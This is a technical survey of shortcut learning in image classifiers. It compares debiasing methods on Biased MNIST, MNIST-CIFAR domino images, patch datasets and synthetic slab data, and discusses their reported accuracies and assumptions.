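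### High accuracy with no conflicting images

ReBias scored only about 22% with 60 conflicting images. Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey (2020), in *Latent Adversarial Debiasing*, trained with no conflicting images (ρ = 1) and reported 98.8% accuracy on test images with random colours.

Their method creates the missing images.

1. An autoencoder learns to compress each training image into a short code and to rebuild the image from it. The code consists of entries from a fixed list of 20 patterns.
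2. A small classifier with one hidden layer learns to predict the digit from the code. Darlow and colleagues expect it to rely on colour.
3. For each training image, the method changes the code in 20 small steps, each of which makes the small classifier less certain of its answer. After each step it replaces the entries with the nearest patterns from the list, which keeps the result close to a realistic image.
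4. The autoencoder turns the changed code back into an image. The digit keeps almost the same shape, but its background colour no longer identifies it.
5. A larger network trains on these new images with the original labels.

At ρ = 1, the rules "follow the colour" and "follow the shape" both classify every training image correctly. The images and labels don't show which rule the designer intended, so the method needs an assumption to choose between them. Darlow and colleagues assume that the wrong cue is the one that is easier to learn, and that the autoencoder's code represents it separately enough for the method to change it without destroying the other cue.

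Both assumptions hold for a plain background colour behind a digit. If the task were to name the colour, the training images could be the same, with each label standing for a colour instead of a digit. The method would still remove the colour, even though colour would now be the core cue.

ReBias can also work without conflicting examples if the designer specifies which input is the shortcut. Bahng and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with two input numbers, one of which was a shortcut that predicted the answer perfectly in training. They specified the shortcut by giving ReBias's second network only that number. ReBias scored 89% on unbiased data, compared with 55% for ordinary training.

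In the latent adversarial experiment, the ordinarily trained network scored 0.00% on the test with random colours, although a network that follows colour should score about 10%. The zero suggests that the test set contained only images whose colour conflicted with the digit. This would not weaken the main result, since those images are harder. On the original black-and-white MNIST test images, the latent adversarial method scored 95.4% and ordinary training scored 10.6%.

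The second assumption is harder to satisfy when the cue is not a plain colour. Darlow and colleagues also tested their method on CIFAR-10 photographs in which each class had its own type of image damage, such as fog or pixelation. It reached 39.9%, compared with 12.2% for ordinary training. They explain that some damage destroys parts of the picture, so it cannot always be separated from the object.

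### Recent work on Biased MNIST

Researchers still use Biased MNIST and similar datasets. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) trains image-generating diffusion models on Biased MNIST to study bias amplification, in which the link between colour and digit is stronger in the generated images than in the training data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests a method for finding shortcuts inside a network without colour labels, using digits in ten colours with a correlation strength of 0.95. At that strength, a network trained in the ordinary way on Biased MNIST scores 96.9%, so a similar network would rely little on colour and the method would have little to detect.

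The most detailed recent results come from De Moura Matos and colleagues. In March 2026, they asked whether an ordinarily trained network already contains a smaller network that relies less on colour. Their method, BISE, keeps all 531,210 weights fixed and learns only which of the network's 240 filters to switch off.

BISE gives each filter one adjustable number and removes the filter if the number ends up below zero. Training adjusts these numbers to lower both the classification loss, with extra weight on conflicting images, and the amount of colour information that a separate classifier can extract from the network's features.

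For ten digits and ten colours, the weights in the classification loss are

1/(10ρ) for an aligned image and 9/(10(1 − ρ)) for a conflicting one.

At ρ = 0.99, the weights are about 0.1 for aligned images and 90 for conflicting ones, so one conflicting image counts as much as 891 aligned ones. Conflicting images then make up 90% of the total weight, which is also their share of the unbiased test set.

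| Accuracy on the unbiased test set | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 10.0% |
| BISE, weights unchanged | 96.1% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 15.7% |
| BISE, then further training | 98.1% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% |
| Share of parameters removed | 21% | 30% | 35% | 86% |

At the three weaker settings, removing filters alone raises accuracy above 90%. The networks must therefore have learned much about shape, even though their predictions often followed colour. At ρ = 0.997, for example, a network trained in the ordinary way misclassifies about a third of the unbiased test set, but switching off some of its filters, without changing its remaining weights, reduces the error to 9%.

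The extra weight on conflicting images accounts for most of the improvement. At ρ = 0.99, BISE scored 91.9% with neither the extra weight nor the colour penalty, 96.0% with the extra weight alone, 91.1% with the colour penalty alone and 96.1% with both. The smaller network keeps much of its colour information. A classifier trained on its features predicted the colour correctly 82% of the time, down from 98% before the filters were removed.

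BISE requires colour labels for the training images, but De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced them with the predictions of another network trained for one epoch. This works because networks learn colour first, and it lowered accuracy by less than half a point at each of the three weaker settings. Barbano and colleagues had already used this early learning of colour in a method that groups training images by their features in a biased network. At ρ = 0.995, their method reached 92.9% accuracy when the biased network was trained for 10 epochs but only 74.4% when it was trained for 80, because by then its features also reflected shape.

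Several of these methods use some unbiased data for tuning, which is a form of oracle selection. Barbano and colleagues use an unbiased validation set to choose their settings, and BISE uses one to choose when to stop. Taking the final network instead lowers BISE's score from 96.1% to 95.7% at ρ = 0.99, and from 90.8% to 88.3% at ρ = 0.997.

Comparisons with older methods need more caution, because De Moura Matos and colleagues list earlier scores for those methods beside their own new runs. At ρ = 0.997, ReBias beat ordinary training by at least 13 points in both experiments that trained the two methods under the same conditions. It appears to have no benefit in the table by De Moura Matos and colleagues, which gives ReBias 65.8% and ordinary training 66.1%.

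At ρ = 0.999, BISE found no good smaller network. Nahon and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the approach, which used a full unbiased training set to choose which weights to keep, but it reached only 22.3%. With 60 conflicting images, ordinary training therefore seems to teach the network too little about shape for switching off parts of it to help.

The 60 conflicting images, six per digit, still contain enough information to learn from. Training BISE's smaller network further, with the extra weight on these images, raised its accuracy from 15.7% to 60.5%, although the results varied a lot between runs. Nahon and colleagues list 94.0% at the same setting for a 2021 method by Youngkyu Hong and Eunho Yang, which uses colour labels to compare images of the same digit on different backgrounds. Ordinary training, which doesn't use colour labels to identify the conflicting images, needs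 about a hundred of them per digit to do as well.

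## Which half of an MNIST-CIFAR image does a network use?

When the digit and the photograph both predict the label in every training image, a network trained in the usual way uses the digit and ignores the photograph. If the digit doesn't match the label in even 1% of the training images, the network also learns to recognise the photograph, although its answers may still follow the digit. Researchers have since found ways to make networks use the photograph even when the digit always matches the label, mostly by preventing them from using whatever an earlier network relied on.

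### How the images are built

Shah and colleagues stack a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. They pad each digit to 32 by 32 pixels and copy it into three colour channels to match the photograph, so the stacked image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs each of cars and trucks, so each photograph has to appear about five times on average.

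The dataset contains no conflicting images and no wrong labels. The digit alone determines the class, and the photograph alone nearly does. GoogLeNet, a 2014 convolutional network, reaches 95.4% accuracy using only the photographs. Unlike on Coloured MNIST, a network could fit the training data with either cue or both, so the training error does not determine which it will use.

### What makes one cue simpler than another

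Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. Suppose the cue is a single number between −1 and 1. If one class always has values above 0.1 and the other always has values below −0.1, one threshold separates them. If the classes instead alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues call this a 5-slab, and a k-slab needs k − 1 pieces.

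They apply this definition exactly only to artificial data made of such numbers. For the images they argue by analogy, treating the digit as the one-threshold cue and the photograph as the slab. The digit is almost certainly simpler, since a linear classifier can separate zeros from ones but cars and trucks need a much more complex boundary. But nobody has counted the pieces for cars and trucks, so we can't use the definition to measure how much simpler the digit is.

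### The randomisation test

To find out which half a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues break the link between one half and the label. They keep each test image's photograph and label but replace its digit with one drawn at random from the whole dataset, so the new digit matches the label only half the time. They then keep the digit and label and replace the photograph in the same way.

The table gives the expected accuracy of three hypothetical networks that read both halves perfectly. The third network gives the halves equal weight and guesses when they indicate different classes.

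| Network uses | Digits randomised | Photographs randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Only the digit | 50% | 100% |
| Only the photograph | 100% | 50% |
| Both equally | 75% | 75% |

A network can rely on a cue weakly, so that the cue affects its confidence but not its accuracy. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the network's raw outputs before and after randomising the cue. If the outputs stay the same when the photographs change, the photographs do not affect even the network's confidence.

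### Four networks that ignore the photograph

They trained four convolutional networks: MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They also tried two other pairings of digits and photographs to check whether the result depended on the choice of classes. The scores below are AUCs, which measure how well the outputs separate the two classes. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

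| Classes | Unchanged test images | Photographs randomised | Digits randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and car, 1 and truck | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| 1 and car, 4 and truck | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| 0 and aeroplane, 1 and ship | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.54 |

All four networks match the pattern in the first row of the previous table. Changing the photographs also barely changed their raw outputs. The few scores of 0.53 and 0.54 could reflect slight use of the photographs, but far less than GoogLeNet makes of them to reach 95.4% accuracy from photographs alone.

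A different kind of test supports the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change to the pixels that would make DenseNet121 fail when added to any image. The change they found had 99.3% of its strength in the digit half.

These networks trained for at most 500 epochs and stopped once the training loss fell below 0.01. A network can reach that loss using only the digits, which leaves little error for further training to correct. A later study of domino images examined whether longer training would help.

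### The slab data and the theorem

Shah and colleagues built the artificial data to check that the complex cues were learnable and that their result did not depend on one kind of network. In the main version, each example has 50 numbers, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One is a one-threshold cue and the other 49 are 5-slabs. They then rotated the data at random so that no input number contains a cue by itself.

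Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used only the one-threshold cue. Randomising all 49 slabs at once left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising the one-threshold cue lowered it to about 0.5. The result was the same with 2,000 hidden units and 249 slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the one-threshold cue, networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so neither the amount of data nor the size of the network had prevented them from doing so before.

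Changing the optimiser, activation function, weight penalty or amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) made no difference on the slab data. Changing the starting weights helped somewhat. When Shah and colleagues started networks from weights that already classified the data with 7-slabs, the networks kept some of their reliance on the slabs but also began to use the simple cue during further training. Networks that started halfway between those weights and random ones ended up using the simple cue alone.

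The theorem concerns an even simpler dataset. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has d input numbers:

- x₁ = y, the simple cue
- x₂ = 0 if y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random if y = +1, which makes it a 3-slab
- x₃ to x_d are random noise

The network has one hidden layer of k units, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative. Training adjusts only the weights into these units. Shah and colleagues prove that after a fixed number of gradient steps, the network almost certainly has a tiny test error and weights of about 2/√k in size on x₁. The weights on x₂ are smaller by a factor of at least about √d, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 100.

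The proof follows the gradient. Each step changes a weight according to how well its input correlates with the label, averaged over the examples that activate the unit. Every such example pushes the weight on x₁ in the same direction. Examples with y = −1 don't affect the weight on x₂, because their x₂ is zero. Half of the examples with y = +1 push that weight up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The weight on x₁ therefore grows steadily while the weight on x₂ stays close to its small random starting value. By the time this could change, the network already classifies nearly every example correctly.

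The theorem covers only these first steps. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for the end of training, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. Their data can have any number of complex cues, as long as all the inputs are independent of one another given the label. If a single threshold on one input separates the classes with a wide enough gap, and training converges, the final network depends only on that input. Neither theorem applies to the deep networks that Shah and colleagues trained on images, so the evidence for those networks comes from the experiments.

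Morwani and colleagues also extend the randomisation test to data without separate halves. They look for a small set of directions in the input that meets two conditions. Replacing everything outside those directions with the same part of another example must leave a network's output unchanged, and a second network must be able to classify the data well from that part alone. In MNIST-CIFAR, the first condition corresponds to swapping the photographs without changing the network's output, and the second to GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy on photographs alone.

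### When the simple cue is the less accurate one

In the experiments so far, ignoring the complex cues did not lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues also made a version where it does. They gave the simple cue an uninformative value close to zero in 10% of the examples. A threshold on that cue gets half of these right by luck, so the cue alone can reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 numbers were 7-slabs, each of which still predicted the label perfectly.

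The networks used the simple cue, which predicted the label 95% of the time, and none of the 49 cues that predicted it perfectly. Shah and colleagues tried six network sizes, each with 180 combinations of training settings. The best networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and randomising the simple cue reduced this to about 50%. Adding the simple cue made the networks less accurate, since the same kinds of network reached about 100% without it.

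The networks reached at least 98.4% training accuracy, which the simple cue alone cannot explain. They must have memorised many of the uninformative examples instead of learning a slab that would have classified them all.

This is better evidence of simplicity bias than the result on Coloured MNIST. But Shah and colleagues tested a less accurate simple cue only on slab data. The Biased MNIST results at a correlation strength of 99% suggest that image networks often behave differently.

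### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and it helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two kinds of slab data, with few enough training examples that single networks scored about 75%.

When all the cues were 5-slabs, different networks relied on different ones by chance, and combining five or ten networks improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. When the data contained a simple cue that allowed at most 75% accuracy alongside 7-slabs that allowed perfect accuracy, every network relied on the simple cue. The networks all failed on the same examples, and ensembles of three, five and ten stayed at 75%. Shah and colleagues report this failure of ensembles only for slabs, though later work sometimes describes it as a result on MNIST-CIFAR images.

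Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors, on both slabs and images. Using more cues should make a network harder to fool, because the attacker then has to change all of them. On slab data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, adversarially trained networks relied on several 5-slabs rather than just one. They still ignored the 7-slabs, even though these had wider gaps between the classes and were therefore harder to attack. When the attacks allowed in training were too strong for a network that used only the 5-slabs, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

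On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised the accuracy of three networks under attack from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues conclude that these networks still ignored the photograph. Their table contradicts this by listing accuracies near 50% with the photographs randomised, but that column seems to be mislabelled and to show results with the digits randomised.

The attack may also have favoured the digit. It could change every pixel by up to 0.3, whereas researchers usually allow only about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black-and-white digit remains readable after a change of 0.3, but a photograph can lose most of its detail. A network that relied on the photograph would have done badly in this training, so we can't infer much from the result about whether a weaker attack would encourage a network to use both halves.

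### When the digit is sometimes wrong

Shah and colleagues kept the digit perfectly predictive of the label in every image experiment. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often the digit agreed with the label, using 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. They treated the digit as the shortcut cue and the lower half as the core cue, which always determined the label. The lower half was a second digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress) or a photograph (car or truck).

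A ResNet-20 was trained on each version and evaluated on an unbiased test set. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of lower half, which agrees with the original result.

At correlation strengths of 99% and 95%, the networks did much better on the test images, and better still when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the digit with a black square. In a training set of 50,000 images, a strength of 99% would leave 500 conflicting images, close to the 600 that were enough for networks to learn shape on Biased MNIST.

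The 95% setting is also the closest image counterpart to the slab experiment with a 95% cue, but here the networks did learn the more accurate cue. The difference may come from the examples where the simple cue fails. In the slab data, the simple cue is uninformative in those examples, whereas in a conflicting domino image the digit clearly indicates the wrong class. This is only one possible explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways, including the networks used.

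### Learned but not used

The randomisation test measures whether one half of the image affects the network's output. It cannot show whether the network has learned to recognise that half, because the last layer might give the half's features too little weight to change the output.

The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of each network fixed and trained a new linear classifier on the features, using an unbiased set of images. If the new classifier can identify the lower half, the information must already be in the features.

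At 99% and 95%, the new classifier identified all three kinds of lower half almost as well as a network trained with the digit blacked out. Even at 100% it did well on the second digit and the clothing. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 0% can therefore still have features that distinguish coats from dresses. On coloured digits, Kirichenko and colleagues could likewise recover the shape almost as well as possible from networks with 0% worst-group accuracy.

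The photograph at 100% correlation is the exception, because photographs are so much harder to classify than digits. This is the case Shah and colleagues studied. Kirichenko and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones, which concerned only perfect correlation and the network's output.

Replacing the last layer is also a correction method, which they call deep feature reweighting. It has three steps.

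1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small, unbiased set of images.

The third step is ordinary logistic regression, so it takes very little compute. On the bird photographs of Sagawa and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The method needs images labelled for both cues, including some where the cues conflict. It relies on these images more than oracle selection does, because it uses them to train the last layer's weights as well as to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that almost every competing method already uses such images for tuning, and that anyone who has them should also use them to improve the network.

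### How much of the photograph remains in the features

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied how networks come to neglect complex cues over the course of training. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. At first, each hidden unit changes almost independently of the others. Its input weights v turn towards directions where the function

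G(v) = (1/2n) Σ yᵢ · max(v·xᵢ, 0)

is as far from zero as possible. G measures how well the unit's output agrees with the labels over the n training examples. Units that reach the best directions grow much faster than the rest, which soon stop mattering. The number of best directions depends on the data and not on the number of units, so a wider network does not learn a wider range of features at this stage.

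Earlier proofs required data that a single straight boundary could separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov also cover data with no such boundary, where the examples form four clusters at right angles and opposite clusters share a label. They prove that the network ends up with only the four features it found at the start. The proof assumes that a network with only four units behaves the same way, which they checked by simulation.

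They then tested whether a deep network also loses complex features as training continues. Their domino images have ten classes. In training, the digit i always sits above a photograph from CIFAR-10's class i, and at test the pairing is random. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 epochs. At intervals, they trained a linear classifier to identify the photograph's class from the network's features for the test images.

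This classifier reached at most about 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for the same network trained on plain photographs. The features identified the digit about 99% of the time. With perfect correlation, the features therefore contain some information about the photograph, but much less than the network could have learned. Even this information may be incidental, since the random starting weights already preserve some of the photograph, and features useful for classifying digits may also help a little with photographs.

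Longer training did not help. When Tsoy and Konstantinov limited the size of the linear classifier's weights, its accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the limit, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. Information about the photograph was still present, but it had become very weak compared with that about the digit.

Whether a network has learned a cue is therefore partly a matter of degree. A linear classifier with no limit on its weights may recover a cue that is too faint to be useful in practice. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early or adding layers that rescale the features, but warn that stopping early could reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

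### Making a network use the photograph

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks that do use the photograph on the original two-class task, without changing the images or labels. The method repeatedly trains a small four-layer network, each time preventing it from using the patterns that mattered most in earlier rounds.

These patterns come from the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as a sum

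W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the layer's input, each uᵢ is the layer's response to it, and σᵢ is the strength of that response.

1. Train the network until it converges, typically for 2,000 epochs.
2. In every layer, record the three input patterns with the largest σᵢ.
3. Start again from new random weights. At every training step, remove any part of the update that lies along a recorded pattern, and do the same to the weights themselves.

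The third step replaces the gradient ∇W with ∇W(I − VVᵀ), where the columns of V are the recorded patterns. Each round adds three patterns per layer to the list.

The patterns in the first layer are images. In the first round, the top two detected the digits 0 and 1 and had little signal in the photograph half. In later rounds, the patterns responded to finer and finer curves in the digits, and eventually to the photograph as well.

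Yunis tested the networks by replacing one half of each image with its counterpart from the other class. This is harsher than the randomisation test, because a network that uses only the digit misclassifies every image whose digit is swapped. In early rounds, swapping the digits produced an error rate of almost 100%, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In late rounds, the error rate was above 70% when the photographs were swapped and below 50% when the digits were swapped.

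The method works by removing the digit. It does not produce one network that uses both halves well, and errors on ordinary validation images rose from round to round as the networks relied more on the harder cue. It also does not determine which round's network to keep. That choice cannot be based on the training labels, because the early networks fit them just as well and make fewer errors on new images of the same kind.

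The internal features changed less clearly than the outputs. A linear classifier identified the photograph with 65.1% accuracy from the middle layers of early networks and 69.3% from those of late networks, but the late results had a spread of 3.9 points. Both scores are far below GoogLeNet's 95.4%, though a small network without convolutions would be worse at recognising photographs anyway.

Two related approaches failed to make networks use the photograph. One treated each layer's weights as one long list of numbers and kept new updates at right angles to earlier ones. With so many dimensions, updates can easily meet this condition without the network learning anything new. The other was Muon, a recent optimiser that gives relatively more weight to a layer's weaker patterns.

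Yunis's own method also stopped helping on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 classes. Blocking earlier patterns gave 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, probably because a network can relearn the same features in a different arrangement. Penalising similarity between the networks' features, much as ReBias does, raised accuracy to 35.7%. However, this test measures how useful the features are on new photographs, not whether a network has overcome a planted shortcut.

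### Training several different networks

Other methods train several networks on the same data and push them to differ. Morwani and colleagues remove from the inputs the directions that the first network used, then train a second network on the result. On photographs, combining the two networks made predictions more robust to random noise in the images.

Damien Teney and colleagues introduced a harder version of the domino image in 2021. Their collages have four blocks, one each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All four blocks predict the label in training. In each of four test sets, only one block still predicts the label and the other three are randomised, so comparing a network's scores across the sets shows which block it uses. Networks trained in the ordinary way again mainly use the MNIST digit.

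Their method trains a set of networks together and compares their input gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects a network's output. A penalty discourages any two networks from having similar gradients. In a collage, networks that use different blocks respond to different pixels, so the penalty encourages them to use different blocks. The method is less suited to ordinary photographs, where cues often share the same pixels.

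Teney and colleagues accept that the training data cannot determine which network to use. They leave that choice to a separate step, which needs other information, such as images from a different environment.

D-BAT, which Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses unlabelled images from a different distribution during training. It trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to classify the training images correctly while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. Suppose the unlabelled images are domino images with randomly paired halves. If the first network uses the digit, a second network that also uses it will make the same predictions, and the training loss will penalise it. A network that uses the photograph will disagree on about half of the unlabelled images while still fitting the training labels.

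D-BAT therefore needs the mixed images, though not their labels. Yunis points out that a designer may not know what kind of test data to expect. If every available image had a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck, a network that used the photograph would give the same answers as one that used the digit, and requiring them to disagree could not favour either.

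## What changes when the cue is moved, replaced by a patch or joined by another?

Models trained in the ordinary way rely to some degree on the added cue in every task below, whether the cue is a colour, a patch or a pair of colours. The performance of correction methods varies more with the cue. PGI is among the best methods when the digit's strokes are coloured, but when the background is coloured instead, it is the worst at two of four settings. With two colour cues, a model trained with Learning from Failure stops relying on one and starts relying on the other.

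### Coloured strokes

Nam and colleagues coloured the strokes of each digit and left the background black. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used the same design with ten colours. Between 0.5% and 5% of its training images were conflicting, and the networks were fully connected with three hidden layers.

They tested the correction method of Nam and colleagues, Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains two networks together. The first gives extra weight to images it already finds easy, so it tends to learn colour. The second gives each image the weight

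W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the first and second networks' losses on that image. The first network does well on aligned images, so their weight is small. It does badly on conflicting images, so theirs is close to 1.

Lee and colleagues' own method adds a step to this. It learns separate features for shape and colour, then swaps the colour features between images to create artificial conflicting examples. The table gives accuracy on an unbiased test set.

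| Conflicting training images | Ordinary training | LfF | Feature swapping | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 65.2% | 70.5% |
| 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% | 97.0% |

ReBias scores 35 points higher than ordinary training with 1% conflicting images, but on Biased MNIST it had no advantage at that level. The type of network may explain much of this difference. ReBias was designed for convolutional networks, and its scores here are within three points of those of an ordinarily trained convolutional network on Biased MNIST.

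Lee and colleagues also tested whether the number of different conflicting images matters more than their share of each training batch. They drew the conflicting images from either the 1% or the 5% dataset, and had them make up either about 1% or half of each batch.

| Source of conflicting images | About 1% of each batch | Half of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% dataset | 49.9% | 67.2% |
| 5% dataset | 78.0% | 83.8% |

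Training the network on five times as many different conflicting images raised accuracy by 28 points, even though it saw them no more often. Showing it the smaller set about 60 times as often raised accuracy by only 17 points. Lee and colleagues explain that a network can memorise a small set of images without learning the full variety of digit shapes.

### The same kind of colour behind the digit

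Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, compared coloured strokes with coloured backgrounds, using the same fully connected design and settings for both. Their method, DebiAN, also trains two networks alternately.

1. The first network, the discoverer, sorts the images of each digit into two groups. It looks for the split that makes the classifier's average confidence in the right answer differ most between the groups, by minimising −log |P₁ − P₂|, where P₁ and P₂ are the two averages. A second penalty stops it from putting every image in one group.
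2. The classifier then trains with up to twice the normal weight on images from the group where it does worse.

PGI, which Faruk Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2021, also has to find the groups itself. It chooses them to maximise the IRMv1 penalty, then trains the classifier to give similar predictions in each group. The earlier method EIIL finds groups the same way but then applies IRM to them.

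Li and colleagues average the accuracy on aligned images with the accuracy on conflicting images, so a network that uses only colour scores 50%.

| Colour on | Correlation strength | Ordinary training | LfF | PGI | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 99.5% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 64.4% | 62.4% |
| Strokes | 99% | 59.4% | 64.6% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Strokes | 98% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 77.6% |
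| Strokes | 95% | 85.3% | 77.0% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Background | 99.5% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| Background | 99% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 56.1% | 71.3% |
| Background | 98% | 60.9% | 76.1% | 59.8% | 76.7% |
| Background | 95% | 77.5% | 75.7% | 65.3% | 85.3% |

PGI has the highest scores of the five methods when the strokes are coloured (99.5% and 98%) but the lowest when the backgrounds are coloured (98% and 95%), below even ordinary training. The 95% figure averages three runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Li and colleagues suspect that PGI is too sensitive to its settings, such as the weight of its penalty. They did not retune it for the backgrounds, so the comparison shows only that one group of settings did not carry over.

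LfF's rank depends on how the score is calculated. With backgrounds at 99%, LfF gets 67.9% of conflicting images and 52.2% of aligned ones right, compared with 42.6% and 100% for DebiAN. Li and colleagues average the two accuracies, which puts DebiAN 11 points ahead. On an unbiased ten-colour test set, where nine images in ten are conflicting, the same accuracies would put LfF ahead by 66% to 48%.

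Ordinary training does worse with coloured backgrounds than with coloured strokes. At 99%, its accuracy on conflicting images is 5.4% with backgrounds and 18.7% with strokes. The background covers many more pixels than the strokes, which may make its colour easier for a fully connected network to learn.

Ordinary training scored much higher on Biased MNIST than on the task of Nam and colleagues. The position of the colour cannot explain the difference, because moving the colour to the background made a fully connected network worse. The more likely reason is that Biased MNIST was tested with a convolutional network, although other training settings also differed.

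### Patches and watermarks

A patch and the digit occupy different pixels, whereas the digit's colour and shape occupy the same ones. This makes patches useful for testing explanation methods, which estimate how much each pixel affects a network's answer. If the important pixels are in the patch, the network is using the shortcut, but if they are in a coloured stroke, it could be using either colour or shape.

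Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST to test a way of training networks with explanations. Its grey square covers 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner, and the training shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9. The designer supplies a mask A, which is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then adds the penalty

λ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²,

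where x_d is the value of pixel d and p_k is the predicted probability of digit k. The penalty is large if small changes to the masked pixels would change the predictions. It therefore discourages the use of the square, but the designer has to know where the square is.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) includes a watermark experiment that corrects the images instead of the training loss. It tests three watermarks separately: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varies, and a small signature in the bottom-right corner. Each appears on every 6 in the training data. In the final test set, 20% of images have the watermark, regardless of the digit.

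A shortcut for one digit has a limited effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a network labels an image as a 6 exactly when it has the watermark, and makes no other mistakes. It misclassifies the watermarked images of other digits (18% of the test set) and the unmarked 6s (another 8%), so it still scores 74%. A network that relies entirely on a ten-colour cue scores about 10%.

The correction method, DictXAI, learns a dictionary of 400 small patterns from the watermarked images and writes each image as a sum of a few of them. It calculates how much each pattern contributes to the network's output, ranks the patterns by the share of that contribution that falls on the watermark, and subtracts the top-ranked ones from the images. A network trained on the cleaned images was compared with one trained on images without watermarks. It came within 0.7 points for the stripe and 0.2 points for the signature,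 and matched the other network for the dotted line. DictXAI removed between 1.0% and 5.8% of the patterns to get these results. Four other methods, which removed square blocks, Fourier components or wavelets, did not improve on the uncorrected network for the stripe or the dotted line.

Like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, this method needs a mask showing where the shortcut is. Each method's reported result is its best over many removal amounts, chosen using the final test set, which is a form of oracle selection. According to the supplement, the last training step uses cleaned images from a watermarked test set. If the final test set contains the same digits, all the accuracies are probably too high, but the comparison between methods could still be fair.

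### Patch first, then digit, then photograph

In the domino images of Shah and colleagues, the digit was enough to determine the label, and the network ignored the photograph. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, built tasks where the easy cue only narrows the choice. In the first, the network sorts photographs into four classes. During training, cars and cats appear with the digit 1, and dogs and trucks with the digit 2. The digit is in an extra image channel, like a fourth colour, instead of a separate half of the picture.

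The network used the digit first, although the photograph alone determines the label. When Du combined every digit with every kind of photograph at test time, the network classified 99.7% of images with a 1 as cars or cats, and 99% of the dogs with a 1 as cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.2%. A network that used the digit to narrow the label to two classes, and always classified photographs from those two classes correctly, would score 50%.

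The network had still learned a lot from the photographs. It distinguished vehicles from animals with 96.8% accuracy, close to the 98.3% of a network trained on photographs alone. When Du reversed the roles, so that the label followed the digit and the photograph only narrowed the choice, the network relied on the digit and reached 99.2% accuracy.

The next task, Patch-MNIST-CIFAR, adds another channel with a white patch in one corner. It has eight classes, one for each kind of photograph.

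| Patch | Digit | Photograph classes |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Upper left | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Lower right | 5 | 4 and 5 |
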